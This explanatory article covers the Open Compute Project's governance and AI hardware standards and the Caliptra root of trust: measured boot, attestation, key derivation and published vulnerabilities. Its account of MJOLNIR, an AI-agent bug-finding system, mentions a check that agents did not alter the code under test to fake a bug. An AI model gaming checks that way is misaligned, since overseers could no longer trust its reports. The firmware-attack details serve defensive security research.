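# The Open Compute Project and the Caliptra root of trust for AI hardware

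## The Open Compute Project, its members and its AI hardware standards

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is a nonprofit through which cloud companies and their suppliers share designs for data-center hardware, from racks and power supplies to network switches and AI servers. One of its members' designs is Caliptra, an open-source block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022. It sits inside a chip, identifies the chip and reports which firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) was started. Caliptra interests people who work on compute governance, the oversight of AI development through the chips and data centers it needs, because rules about AI chips are hard to enforce if nobody can check which chips an operator has and what runs on them. How much Caliptra could help depends on its engineering and on whether companies adopt it, since OCP's standards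 are voluntary.

### From Prineville to a foundation

In 2009 a small team at Facebook (now Meta), led by the hardware designer Amir Michael, began designing servers for the company's own use. Facebook used their work in a new data center in Prineville, Oregon, and published the designs of both the machines and the building on April 7, 2011. The company said the new data center used 38% less energy than its existing facilities to do the same work, and cost 24% less. It also reported a power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the electricity a site draws to the electricity that reaches the computers, of 1.07. This means an overhead of 7%, compared with the 50% that Facebook took as typical of the industry. These were Facebook's own figures, and they probably overstate the designs' benefits a little because they compared a purpose-built site with older rented ones.

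Much of the saving came from removing equipment. Facebook supplied power to the servers at 277 volts, which eliminated a transformer stage, and used outside air cooled by a water mist instead of chillers. It lost little by giving the designs away because it sells advertising, not servers. If other buyers ordered the same hardware, more factories would make it and the price would fall.

Facebook, Rackspace, Goldman Sachs and Intel set up a foundation later in 2011, according to an old Open Compute Project board page. Frank Frankovsky, who ran hardware design at Facebook, was its first chairman and president. Rocky Bullock, its finance chief from early 2012, became chief executive in 2015. George Tchaparian took over in 2021 and still runs the foundation. *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (Open Compute Project, 2026), a press release from its April summit in Barcelona, quotes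 him as chief executive. The chief technology officer is Zane Ball, a former Intel executive who joined in August 2025, according to Sandhu's *Open Compute Project Foundation strengthens with senior appointments* (2025).

### Who decides

The foundation is a Delaware corporation with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations rather than charities. Its board has eight seats. Until October 2025, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft held one each, alongside Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and Arista Networks, who sits as an individual. AMD, Arm and NVIDIA then joined, as Converge Digest's *OCP Adds AMD, ARM, NVIDIA to Board* reported. The board's makeup was the same in July 2026, when David Ramku of Meta was chair.

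OCP began as a group of buyers, but since the 2025 change, companies that design and sell processors have held half the board seats. All four of Caliptra's founders are also on the board. An outsider who wanted to make Caliptra stricter than chipmakers would like would have to persuade this board.

AMD, Arm and NVIDIA had served on OCP's Advisory Board for the previous two years. The board can make recommendations but cannot act for the foundation. OCP planned to fill their places from its membership of more than 500 companies. Open Compute Project's *Membership Levels & Overview* lists the annual fees as of early 2025 as $5,000 for Community members, $25,000 for Silver, $40,000 for Gold and $50,000 for Platinum, with a separate arrangement for startups. These fees are small for a cloud company. Paying the fee also makes a member eligible for volunteer posts, but a Silver member may hold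 at most 15% of the lead positions of any one type, and a Gold member at most 20%.

Members in the higher tiers must contribute as well as pay. The Open Compute Project's *Amended Contribution Credit Structure* (2020) required one contribution a year from Gold members and two from Platinum members. Under the project's *Amended Tiered Membership Policy*, a member who keeps missing the requirement can renew only at the Silver level.

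The technical work happens in project groups for areas such as servers, racks and power, networking, storage and security. Most of these groups have sub-projects. Members elect the project leads for two-year terms. They also elect representatives to an Incubation Committee, and the foundation appoints the committee's chairs, according to the Open Compute Project's slides for volunteers. No one may hold two leadership posts at once.

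A company that owns a design contributes it to OCP in roughly these steps. It signs a membership agreement and a contributor license agreement, either OCP's own or one from the Open Web Foundation, which writes standard legal terms for open specifications. It then presents the specification to the relevant project group, whose members comment and ask for changes. The project leads check the result against OCP's tenets (openness, impact, efficiency, scale and sustainability), the Incubation Committee votes, and the foundation publishes the document for anyone to download.

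The licenses depend on the type of contribution. For a specification, the contributor grants copyright permission and promises not to enforce its patents that are necessary to implement the specification. Contributors can release design files, such as circuit-board layouts, under a permissive hardware license, which lets users keep improvements private, or a reciprocal one, which requires anyone who distributes a modified design to share the changes. These licenses do not protect users from claims by third parties over rights the contributor never had. In 2015, the British firm BladeRoom sued Facebook, alleging that Facebook had disclosed BladeRoom's trade secrets for prefabricated data centers through OCP. The parties settled in 2018, during the trial.

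OCP also lets a product carry the mark "OCP Accepted" if it complies with an approved specification and its maker has contributed the design files, according to the Open Compute Project's *Annual Fee Schedule(s)*. The mark helps buyers who look for it, but products without it face no penalty. OCP cannot require members to use a specification, even one they helped write, and it has no inspectors or power to impose fines.

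OCP designs reach data centers because large buyers such as Meta and Microsoft write the specifications into their orders, and suppliers build to them. The market research firm IDC, in a study that OCP commissioned, put spending on OCP-recognized equipment at $154 billion in 2025. ServerNews' *IDC* (2026) reported that IDC raised its forecast for 2029 from $295 billion to $800 billion and expects $892 billion in 2030, about half the market, with about $628 billion of that related to AI. The forecasts deserve some caution because OCP commissioned the study, and a rack can count as OCP equipment without having any OCP security features. Still, the 2025 figure shows that voluntary standards can spread widely when the biggest buyers want them.

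### What the process has produced for AI

By the late 2010s, each maker of AI accelerators, the chips that perform AI's intensive calculations, had its own module shape, so server companies had to design a new board for each one. Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu introduced the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) in 2019 to solve this problem. The 102 by 165 millimeter card carries the accelerator and plugs into a board below through two dense connectors. These supply power, link the accelerator to the server's main processor and provide up to seven links to other accelerators.

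Each module has seven links because the companion design, the Universal Baseboard, holds eight modules. Every module can therefore connect directly to every other one, which makes $8 \times 7 / 2 = 28$ connections. The first version of the specification allowed 700 watts per module on a 48-volt supply, and later versions allowed 1,000 watts and more as chips grew hotter. AMD's Instinct accelerators and Intel's Gaudi line have both used the format.

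OAM specifies a module's shape, power and pin positions. It does not specify the protocol that runs over the links or the software on top, so an AMD module and an Intel module can share a form factor but be unable to work together. NVIDIA, which has by far the largest share of the market, kept its own module format, SXM.

The Microscaling (MX) formats standardize something less visible, which is how a chip writes down numbers. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm published the specification through OCP in 2023. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and storing each in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 saves memory and time. But 4 bits allow only sixteen patterns. In the MX version of a 4-bit number the possible magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign, and a model's numbers range far more widely than that. MX deals with this by grouping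 values into blocks of 32 and giving each block one shared 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies every value in it. The storage cost per value is

$$\frac{32 \times 4 + 8}{32} = \frac{136}{32} = 4.25 \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose the largest number in a block is 48. The scale becomes 8, because 48 is 6 × 8 and 6 is the largest magnitude a 4-bit value can represent. A 13 in the same block becomes 13/8 = 1.625, which rounds to 1.5 and converts back to 12. A 1 becomes 0.125, which rounds to 0. A large value therefore reduces the precision of the other numbers in its block, which is why blocks hold only 32 numbers. The specification also covers 6-bit and 8-bit values, which take 6.25 and 8.25 bits each by the same calculation.

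OpenAI used the 4-bit MX format for most of the weights of gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. NVIDIA, which co-wrote the MX standard, supports the format in its Blackwell chips. It later developed a competing format, NVFP4, which it also promotes. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 values and a finer scale, and takes about 4.5 bits per value. OCP's rules don't prohibit members from developing competing formats.

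Other OCP work for AI covers most of what surrounds the chip. Meta has contributed a line of AI servers, including the eight-GPU Big Sur (2015), Grand Teton (2022) and the Catalina rack (2024). OCP's Open Rack holds wider equipment than the traditional 19-inch rack and powers it through a shared metal bar. In 2024, Meta and the rack maker Rittal were planning for 92 kilowatts or more per rack. NVIDIA's fully liquid-cooled MGX 1.2 designs go up to 250 kilowatts, according to *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (Mitchell, 2026).

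Microsoft contributed SONiC, an operating system that runs on network switches from many vendors, in 2016, and the project moved to the Linux Foundation in 2022. OCP groups also write common rules for chiplets, small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer joins in one package, so that chiplets from different companies can fit together. Another group, which includes most of the big chip and cloud companies, works on silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong answer without raising an error. During a 54-day stretch of training its Llama 3 model, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and traced six of them to silent data corruption.

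AI used to be one application of this work and is now its main subject. OCP grouped its AI projects under the Open Systems for AI initiative in 2024. Open Compute Project's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision* (2025) announced a second initiative, Open Data Center for AI, which covers power, cooling, mechanical design and monitoring. The same month, Google, Meta and Microsoft initiated an open letter calling for collaboration on such problems. Converge Digest's *Open Compute Project Summit 2025* (2025) reported that Tchaparian called OCP "the premier organization for AI" before a record crowd of more than 11,000 at the October 2025 summit.

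A year later, the reported attendance was 15,000, and the organizers turned away people who had booked travel without registering, according to *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP* (Martin, 2026). NVIDIA contributed the rack and tray designs of Vera Rubin, its current generation of AI systems. *OPC Global Summit* (Patrizio, 2026) found that the hardware on view was all related to AI. OCP's scope has also widened to include the data center building. According to DIGITIMES's *AI巨擘聯手制定資料中心建物OCP標準 引領電源與散熱鏈卡位2027年新商機* (2026), Google, Meta, NVIDIA and AMD issued version 0.7 of an Open Data Center Specification through OCP in 2026 because power per rack was rising and old sites were difficult to refit.

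Security is a smaller part of this work. The April 2026 press release from Barcelona lists eight groups of newly approved contributions, in areas such as direct-current power, energy storage, Ethernet and chiplets, and none is about security. One press release is weak evidence of priorities, but it fits with the organization's members mostly rushing to get power and cooling to their chips.

### Why operators want proof of firmware

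The members share a security problem that comes from how they buy hardware. A cloud server contains many processors besides the main one, including controllers in the network card and solid-state drives, accelerators, and the baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. Each runs its own firmware, often from a different vendor. Firmware starts before the operating system and keeps running underneath it, so wiping the disk does not remove a malicious version and ordinary security software usually cannot detect one.

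In 2019, researchers at the security company Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management controller, and returned the server. When they rented the same server again, the change was still there. An attacker could have left malicious firmware for the next customer. Checking the version number that the firmware reports is no defense, since malicious firmware can report a false one.

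A sound check has to begin from a root of trust, the part of a system that everyone must trust because every other security check starts from it. In a chip, this is typically a small program in read-only memory, along with a secret or a key that the manufacturer sets permanently in the hardware. A root of trust can support two ways of starting a device.

In secure boot, each stage runs only if its signature is valid. The permanent program checks the vendor's signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it, that piece checks the next, and the chain stops at the first failure. Measured boot blocks nothing. Before each stage runs, the device computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the code changes, and records the result for later. A common method keeps one running value $R$ and folds each new measurement $m$ into it with a hash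 function $H$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The bars mean that the two values are joined end to end. Because nobody can reverse $H$, firmware that starts later cannot erase the record of what started before it.

Secure boot and measured boot catch different problems. A two-year-old firmware version with a known vulnerability still has a genuine signature, so secure boot may well let it run unless the device also enforces a minimum version. Measured boot would also let it run, but would record its hash.

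An outsider can use that record only through attestation, a signed report of a device's identity and measurements. The outsider, called the verifier, sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs that number together with its measurements, using a private key that it never reveals. The random number stops the device from replaying an old report. The verifier then checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects for approved firmware. A match shows that the device started the approved code, but not that the code is sound, which OCP later addressed with a review program called S.A.F.E.

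In 2017, Microsoft brought Project Cerberus, an early system for protecting server firmware, to OCP as part of a server design it was contributing. Cerberus is a separate security microcontroller that sits on the motherboard between a processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's firmware. When the power comes on, it keeps the processor from starting until it has checked the contents of the flash against a signed list of permitted versions. It then monitors traffic to the flash and blocks unauthorized writes. If the firmware is corrupt, Cerberus can restore a good copy. It can also challenge other components in the server to attest to their own firmware, and use the results to report on the whole machine.

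Cerberus, however, is a separate chip on the motherboard. It can verify the code in the flash memory but cannot check what the processor actually executes, and someone with physical access could tamper with the wires leading to the processor. It also adds a part to every board.

The OCP Security Project, the working group for these questions, addressed the problem by writing common rules. Under its 2020 specification for the attestation of system components, an operator should be able to expect any device to provide a unique cryptographic identity, measurements of its firmware, and signed answers to a verifier's challenge. The specification drew on existing standards, including SPDM, a message format from the industry body DMTF that lets components in a server authenticate one another. Related work in the group dealt with secure boot, recovery from corrupt firmware, and ownership, or how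 control of a device's firmware can pass from its vendor to the company that bought it.

Buyers could cite these documents as requirements in purchase orders, but the documents did not include a circuit design. Every vendor still designed its own root of trust, usually in secret, so an operator with parts from ten vendors had to trust ten separate designs without verifying them. Caliptra's founders proposed a single design, open to inspection, that every vendor would build into its chips.

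## How Caliptra identifies a chip and reports its firmware

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA released Caliptra 0.5, the first public version, on October 18, 2022. AMD competes with NVIDIA to sell processors and Google with Microsoft to rent them out, but they probably cooperated on Caliptra because customers rarely choose a chip for its root of trust, and the variety of designs created extra work for all four. In slides for Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, the founders called that variety a "massive drain" on operations. A single server might hold two chips with incompatible roots of trust and another with none.

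Confidential computing made this more pressing. These cloud services use hardware to protect a customer's data even while a chip is processing it, so that the cloud company's staff cannot read it. The customer then wants evidence about every chip that handles the data. In its launch statement, the Open Compute Project argued that each chip now had to prove its own trustworthiness, which a separate motherboard chip such as Cerberus could not do for it. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, presented Caliptra as a way to produce cryptographic proof of the protections around confidential workloads. The founders had cloud customers in mind, and neither announcement mentioned governments or AI rules.

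OCP publishes the major versions of the Caliptra specification. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open chip designs, maintains the firmware, the test suite and the register-transfer level (RTL) code, the source from which a chip's digital logic is made. It announced this role in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

The four founding companies kept control of the design. Major technical issues need a three-quarters vote of a committee made up of those companies, according to *Caliptra*, an introductory slide deck from the CHIPS Alliance. With one vote per company, any three can overrule the fourth and any two can block a change. Under the CHIPS Alliance charter (2023), other member companies may nominate people to the committee, but volunteers who contribute code have no vote. Under Whitehead and Trippel's *Caliptra Contributing Process*, any change to the architecture,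 boot process or security posture counts as large and needs a written proposal and the committee's approval. A government that wanted Caliptra to record how an AI chip is used would have to follow the same procedure.

Anyone can use and modify the code under its Apache 2.0 license. The committee licenses the Caliptra trademark to keep versions consistent. To use the name for the full version of the block, a chipmaker must use the main hardware components unchanged.

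### From a secret in the fuses to a key for the firmware

Caliptra is a small computer with its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. According to the version 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), it occupies about a quarter of a square millimeter and takes under 200 milliseconds to boot and build its keys. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator measures 814 square millimeters, so Caliptra would occupy about 0.03% of such a chip, which makes silicon area a weak objection to including it. After startup, Caliptra's processor is mostly idle until another part of the chip sends a request. The data that the chip processes does not pass through Caliptra, which by itself records nothing about the AI model running there.

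Caliptra establishes a chip's identity through DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard for deriving keys from a device secret and the hashes of the loaded firmware. Each step of the derivation produces a private key for signing and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. A certificate signed with the previous step's private key authenticates the new public key.

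A chip's identity starts with a 512-bit random number, called the device secret, which the manufacturer stores in encrypted form in fuses that can change only once. When the chip powers on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the secret, uses it to derive the first keys and immediately clears the decrypted copy. Firmware can direct the hardware to use these keys but cannot read them. The encryption offers limited protection because chips of the same design share the decryption key. The CHIPS Alliance tells designers to expect such a shared key to become worthless within a number of quarters, since an attacker can extract it from a single chip, destroying that chip in the process.

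Caliptra derives the initial device identity, or IDevID, from the device secret. In the factory, the chip sends its IDevID public key in a certificate request, and the vendor's certificate authority signs a certificate in which the vendor states that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Nobody can renew the IDevID, because the secret behind it never changes. Someone who copied the secret before delivery could therefore impersonate the chip for the rest of its life.

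The local device identity, or LDevID, reduces that risk. When a chip arrives, its owner can program up to 32 bytes of random data into spare fuses. After the next reset, Caliptra combines this data with the original secret to produce a new LDevID, which someone who stole the secret earlier cannot compute. The owner registers the new LDevID and then accepts only reports that trace back to it.

The scheme is weakest during registration, when a thief who holds the device secret could offer a forged LDevID with a valid IDevID signature. The owner therefore needs other evidence that it is dealing with the chip in its own rack. The spare fuses also eventually run out, so someone who buys the chip second-hand may find none left.

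The last two keys in this chain depend on Caliptra's own firmware, which has two parts. The first mutable code (FMC) is a program that runs straight after the permanent code in read-only memory (ROM). It starts the runtime firmware, which handles requests from then on. If $S$ is the secret at each step and $H$ is a hash function, the ROM computes roughly

$$S_{\text{FMC}} = \text{HMAC}(S_{\text{LDevID}},\; H(\text{FMC}) \,\|\, c)$$

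and the FMC then computes

$$S_{\text{RT}} = \text{HMAC}(S_{\text{FMC}},\; H(\text{runtime firmware})).$$

HMAC is a standard function for mixing a secret with other data, and $c$ is the chip's security configuration, including whether its debugging port is open. Caliptra derives a key pair from each secret. The LDevID key signs the certificate for the FMC's key, and the FMC's key signs the certificate for the runtime key. Both certificates list the hashes that Caliptra measured. The FMC passes $S_{\text{RT}}$ to the runtime firmware but withholds $S_{\text{FMC}}$ and its own private key.

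### When a valid signature is not enough

Caliptra's firmware carries a vendor signature, which shows where the code came from, and an owner signature, which shows that the company operating the chip approved it. Before starting the firmware, the ROM checks the vendor's public keys against a hash in the fuses, so an attacker cannot simply substitute another vendor's keys.

Owners can also fix their own key in the fuses. If they don't, the chip accepts the owner key that comes with the firmware and puts a hash of it in the FMC's certificate, where a verifier can detect a wrong key. Caliptra also compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses. An outdated version fails this check even if both signatures are valid, though a vendor may turn the check off and manage old versions another way. The firmware format has no place for a third signature, such as a regulator's.

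Suppose a cloud customer has approved a runtime image whose hash begins with 7c4e. The vendor then changes one line of the code, and both the vendor and the cloud company sign the new image, whose hash begins with d19a. Secure boot accepts it because both signatures are valid. The device secret, the IDevID, the LDevID and the FMC's key stay the same because none of their inputs changed. But the change in $H(\text{runtime firmware})$ changes $S_{\text{RT}}$, so Caliptra derives a new runtime key and issues a certificate that lists d19a.

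The customer now sends a random number. The runtime firmware derives a further key, certifies it with the runtime key, and uses the new key to sign the number. The customer follows the certificates back to the vendor and finds that every signature is valid. It then compares d19a with its reference value, 7c4e. The two don't match, so the customer can withhold its data.

The new firmware can't hide the change by reporting 7c4e. It can't forge a certificate because it doesn't have the FMC's private key, and it can't reuse the old certificate because it doesn't have the old runtime key needed to sign the customer's random number. But the customer can't tell from the mismatch whether the new code is malicious. It could be a routine security fix that nobody has added to the list of reference values yet, so somebody has to keep that list current.

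Cloud companies also want to replace firmware without restarting the machine, which creates a harder case. Suppose versions A and C are sound, but B has a dangerous flaw. One chip goes straight from A to C, while another passes through B on the way. Both now report C as their current version. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative measurement as well, using the running-hash method of measured boot. If $R_0$ is the starting value, the two chips end with

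$$H(H(R_0 \,\|\, A) \,\|\, C) \quad \text{and} \quad H(H(H(R_0 \,\|\, A) \,\|\, B) \,\|\, C),$$

which differ. A verifier receives a log of the updates, recomputes the final value, and rejects the report if the log and the measurement disagree. While it was running, version B could have altered some other measurements in memory, but it could not have removed itself from this one, since the hardware only allows additions.

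The record starts over whenever the chip boots from a powered-off state. An operator can therefore clear it by cutting the power, so a verifier who wants to know what ran last month must have requested the record then.

### Certificates from operators and tenants

Someone checking a chip normally starts from the vendor's certificate. OCP's Device Identity Provisioning specification, still in development in 2026, would let operators and their tenants install their own certificates. According to a draft, an operator with hardware from many vendors could then check all of it against its own single root key. If an attacker later compromised a vendor's signing system, the operator could still rely on the certificates it had already issued.

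A tenant could certify the FMC's key instead of the LDevID. That key depends on the FMC's hash and the owner's configuration, so changing either would give the chip a different key, and the tenant's certificate would no longer apply. The certificate would apply again if someone restored the earlier code, so a tenant would need a separate revocation list to withdraw it permanently.

The difficult step is proving that a new key belongs to the chip. The SPDM message format already has a command for requesting a certificate, but the device signs the request only with the new key, and anyone could make a key and do the same. Under the OCP scheme, the device also signs the request with a key that already has a trusted certificate, and includes a random number from the party asking. A chip can hold certificates from several parties at once, so an outside inspector could in principle enroll it too,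 if the operator cooperated.

At the start of 2026, several sections of the draft specification were still blank. In August, the CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a talk on it for OCP's October summit. According to the talk's summary, open-source roots of trust such as Caliptra "are expected to adopt" the specification. Early users can send the new messages as an extension to SPDM, and OCP hopes they will become part of SPDM 1.5.

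### Passive mode and subsystem mode

The key chain covers Caliptra's own firmware, but an AI accelerator also runs a good deal of other firmware. The system on a chip (SoC), which is the complete chip around Caliptra, uses one of two modes, and the mode determines how far a verifier can rely on reports about that other firmware.

In passive mode, the SoC controls its own startup. Its boot ROM loads the first piece of SoC firmware, hashes it, and sends the hash to Caliptra before running it. Each piece then does the same for the next. Caliptra stores the hashes and signs them when a verifier requests them. Caliptra's ROM can hold eight hashes before Caliptra's runtime firmware starts, and an SoC that exceeds this limit must disable attestation until the next cold reset.

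Caliptra cannot independently check these hashes. If the SoC's boot ROM hashed an approved image and then ran a different one, Caliptra would sign the approved hash, and the report would pass every cryptographic test. The vendor writes that boot ROM, and publishing Caliptra's code does not open the boot ROM to inspection. This may be acceptable to a cloud customer who already trusts the vendor, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who doesn't.

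Subsystem mode closes part of the gap by letting Caliptra control when the SoC's firmware may run. It adds a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), for the vendor's own startup code. Another component, typically the server's management controller, sends the firmware images to the chip in order. Caliptra checks and starts its own firmware, then checks a signed manifest that lists the approved hashes for the SoC's firmware. It loads the MCU's firmware into memory that the MCU cannot yet access, hashes it, and compares the result with the manifest. If they match, Caliptra sends the signal the MCU needs to run the code. The MCU then fetches the remaining images and requests authorization from Caliptra for each one.

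So Caliptra computes the hash of the MCU's firmware itself and can stop the code from running. Outside the subsystem, the vendor decides how to connect the signal to the chip's other processors, and the CHIPS Alliance only makes recommendations. A vendor could follow them strictly, so that a processor physically cannot start without the signal, or it could let firmware control whether the processor starts.

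Many early designs cannot use subsystem mode. Version 1.0 came out in early 2024, and every 1.x version supports only passive mode, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*. Version 2.0 added subsystem mode in 2025. The 1.x versions could already check firmware signatures made with LMS, a method intended to resist quantum computers. Version 2.0 extended that protection to the chip's identity by signing its certificates with both a conventional elliptic-curve algorithm and ML-DSA, a newer quantum-resistant algorithm that runs on a hardware accelerator called Adams Bridge.

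In October 2025 the CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL for version 2.1, which added ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for establishing shared keys, and a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives. Version 2.1 was still the latest on the release list in May 2026. The program for OCP's October summit included talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB 2.0 connection for delivering boot images and comes with more extensive design tests, but the CHIPS Alliance doesn't appear to have announced a finished release. Describing a chip as containing Caliptra therefore leaves out its version and mode. Even a 2.x design can run in passive mode, so a buyer has to ask which mode the vendor chose.

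### What the specification leaves to others

The threat model in version 2.1 of the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification covers a fairly determined attacker with access to the machine. Such an attacker might heat the chip package above 100°C, pour liquid nitrogen over it, or try to disturb the chip's power supply or infer secrets from its radio emissions. The model excludes any attack that requires removing the package lid.

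This limit is reasonable for a cloud company with guards and locked server rooms. It is less adequate for compute governance, where the operator may have a reason to cheat and can spend months opening as many of its own chips as it likes. The CHIPS Alliance asks vendors to shield the fuses so that reading the device secret ruins the chip, which makes an attack more expensive. But an attacker who extracted the secret could still put it in a counterfeit and use the ruined chip's identity.

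The specification also leaves several parts of production to the chipmaker: foundry integration (fitting the block into a particular manufacturing process), physical design countermeasures, testing and initialization after manufacture, and certification. The vendor is also responsible for security in the factory, on which every later signature depends. With version 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the vendor's certificate authority could submit its own key and receive a genuine certificate for it. Version 2.0 lets the vendor detect a forged or altered request, but the vendor still has to protect the device secrets while programming them.

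The specification describes what the founders intended, and other engineers can check whether the public RTL would do it, but neither can show that a given chip contains that logic. A vendor could change the RTL before manufacture and still issue an ordinary IDevID certificate, since the vendor's own certificate authority signs it. To compare the silicon with the source code, a buyer would have to take a chip apart and photograph its layers, which would destroy that chip and leave the rest of the shipment unchecked. A verifier who accepts the certificate therefore trusts the vendor about the hardware and, in passive mode, about the SoC's boot ROM.

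## What security tests and deployment show about Caliptra

A vendor that builds Caliptra exactly as published also copies any design mistakes. Outsiders have looked for such mistakes since at least 2023, when Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine version 0.9. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), the review covered the ROM and the two pieces of firmware that start after it.

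### Outside reviews under S.A.F.E.

NCC Group followed the rules of an OCP program called Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement, or S.A.F.E. Before S.A.F.E., each large cloud company tended to audit a supplier's firmware itself, so the supplier went through much the same audit with every customer. Under the program, the supplier hires one OCP-approved reviewer, hands over the source code, and gets a chance to fix what the reviewer finds. The reviewer then signs a short report for customers, who never need to see the source code. The report gives the firmware's version and hash, the scope of the review, and known vulnerabilities with their severity.

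A verifier can use the reviewed code's hash as a reference value for attestation, and a match shows that the chip started code that someone outside the company has read. But even a one-line fix changes the hash, and the old report doesn't cover the new version. The supplier also pays the reviewer, a common weakness of audits.

For Caliptra, NCC Group (2023) also published a full 71-page report, with findings on the ROM and on libcaliptra, a library for software that communicates with the block. The report covers version 0.9, which had neither subsystem mode nor the ML-DSA accelerator, so it is of limited use to someone buying a chip now. Caspia Technologies (2026) disclosed some results of its audit of Caliptra in a press release for the design-checking product it sells.

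### AI agents search for bugs

The broadest search so far came in November 2026. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that looks for security bugs in roots of trust. Their code is hard to check without knowing the project. For example, OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. An agent that doesn't know this may report the unusual values as a mistake, or miss places where a programmer forgot to use them.

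MJOLNIR therefore starts with an agent that reads the project's documentation and summarizes its design. Other agents then each examine one source file, using a short threat model. Another agent merges duplicate findings, and a reviewer agent tries to reject each one that remains. If a finding survives, another agent writes a test that should trigger the bug in the project's own simulator or test software. The system then checks that the agent didn't create the bug by altering the code under test.

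The researchers ran MJOLNIR on six targets totaling 72,200 lines of code. Three belong to Caliptra, two to OpenTitan and one to OpenPRoT, a firmware project for the separate chips that check a server's other components. Maintainers confirmed 64 of MJOLNIR's findings as previously unknown security bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware. For that firmware, three maintainers judged a sample of findings without knowing which model or setup had produced them. They confirmed all 24 from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 10 of the 12 sampled from Gemini 4 Argon, and all 3 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of the other 27 bugs, 9 were in Caliptra's code for the MCU, 8 in OpenTitan and 10 in OpenPRoT.

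MacDonald and colleagues ran each model three times on the runtime firmware and counted a bug again whenever it reappeared, so there are fewer distinct bugs than findings. By their approximate matching, the 24 findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash covered 16 distinct bugs.

The maintainers also often disagreed about what counts as a bug. Where more than one of them judged the same finding, they agreed 51% of the time, which is no better than chance by the researchers' statistic. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself, while another also counted missing safeguards. The researchers settled 26 disputed findings by rechecking the code, and ruled that 20 were real bugs. Leaving out every disputed finding would cut the 24 to 18, still with no false alarms.

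The researchers also had ties to Caliptra. Lundin lists it as his affiliation, Trippel co-wrote its contribution rules, and four of the five researchers did the work while at Google, one of Caliptra's founders. Their access to maintainers made the study possible, but a replication by people with no stake in either project would be useful.

MacDonald and colleagues also tested how much MJOLNIR misses. They collected 34 security bugs that were present in Caliptra's core firmware in March 2026 and that maintainers fixed after the training cutoffs of both Gemini models. MJOLNIR found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. The best simpler setup, a single agent, found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. MJOLNIR's first agents spotted 18 with Flash, but the reviewers wrongly dismissed 8 of them. Each result comes from one run, so small differences mean little. The best run missed half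 of the known bugs, and people will probably find more bugs.

The list of 34 security fixes is arguably more informative about Caliptra than the score. The fixes, made over seven months, amount to about one for every 1,100 lines of code. Most of the bugs were not emergencies, as only five led to public advisories and seven of the fixes were extra hardening, such as erasing a secret from memory after use. But at least ten of the 34 affected the ROM, which a vendor cannot change once it has made the chip.

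### Flaws that an update cannot remove

The most troubling of the five advisories for attestation concerns the ROM in subsystem mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that could let an attacker change Caliptra's firmware while attestation still reports the original. The customer in the earlier example would receive the expected hash, 7c4e, while the chip ran modified firmware.

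An attacker would first need control of the MCU's firmware, and Caliptra's maintainers rated the flaw medium, at 5.6 out of 10. That rating seems fair for a cloud company worried about outsiders. But measured boot exists mainly to reveal changed firmware, and here it would fail silently. The flaw affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. The entry lists no chips, so a buyer has to ask the vendor for both the ROM version and the operating mode.

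OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, describes the bug with the most severe rating, 7.2. It could let an MCU firmware update bypass Caliptra's check. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) describes a bug that could let someone alter part of some encrypted data undetected. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) covers a denial of service that an early MJOLNIR prototype found. All three bugs are in runtime firmware, so vendors can fix them with an update. The least severe bug, in OSV's *CVE-2026-11836*, is partly in the ROM. It could allow permission to unlock one chip for debugging to work on another chip in the same set.

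One reading of this record favors Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance announced the version 2.1 hardware code in October 2025, and the ROM flaw was public by August 2026. Chips take years to develop, so some vendors could probably still switch to a corrected ROM before manufacture. MJOLNIR has also checked more than 800 proposed code changes in three root-of-trust projects. Closed designs have had boot ROM flaws too. Those in Apple's phones and Nintendo's Switch became public after the companies had sold millions of devices that they couldn't patch.

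Attackers can also read Caliptra's code. A MJOLNIR run on the runtime firmware cost about $8 to $180, depending on the model, so almost anyone could afford a similar search. A shared design also puts the same flaw in several companies' chips. Openness therefore helps most while a chip is still being designed. Someone who already owns a chip with a flawed ROM may be worse off because the flaw is public.

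### Adams Bridge and its leakage tests

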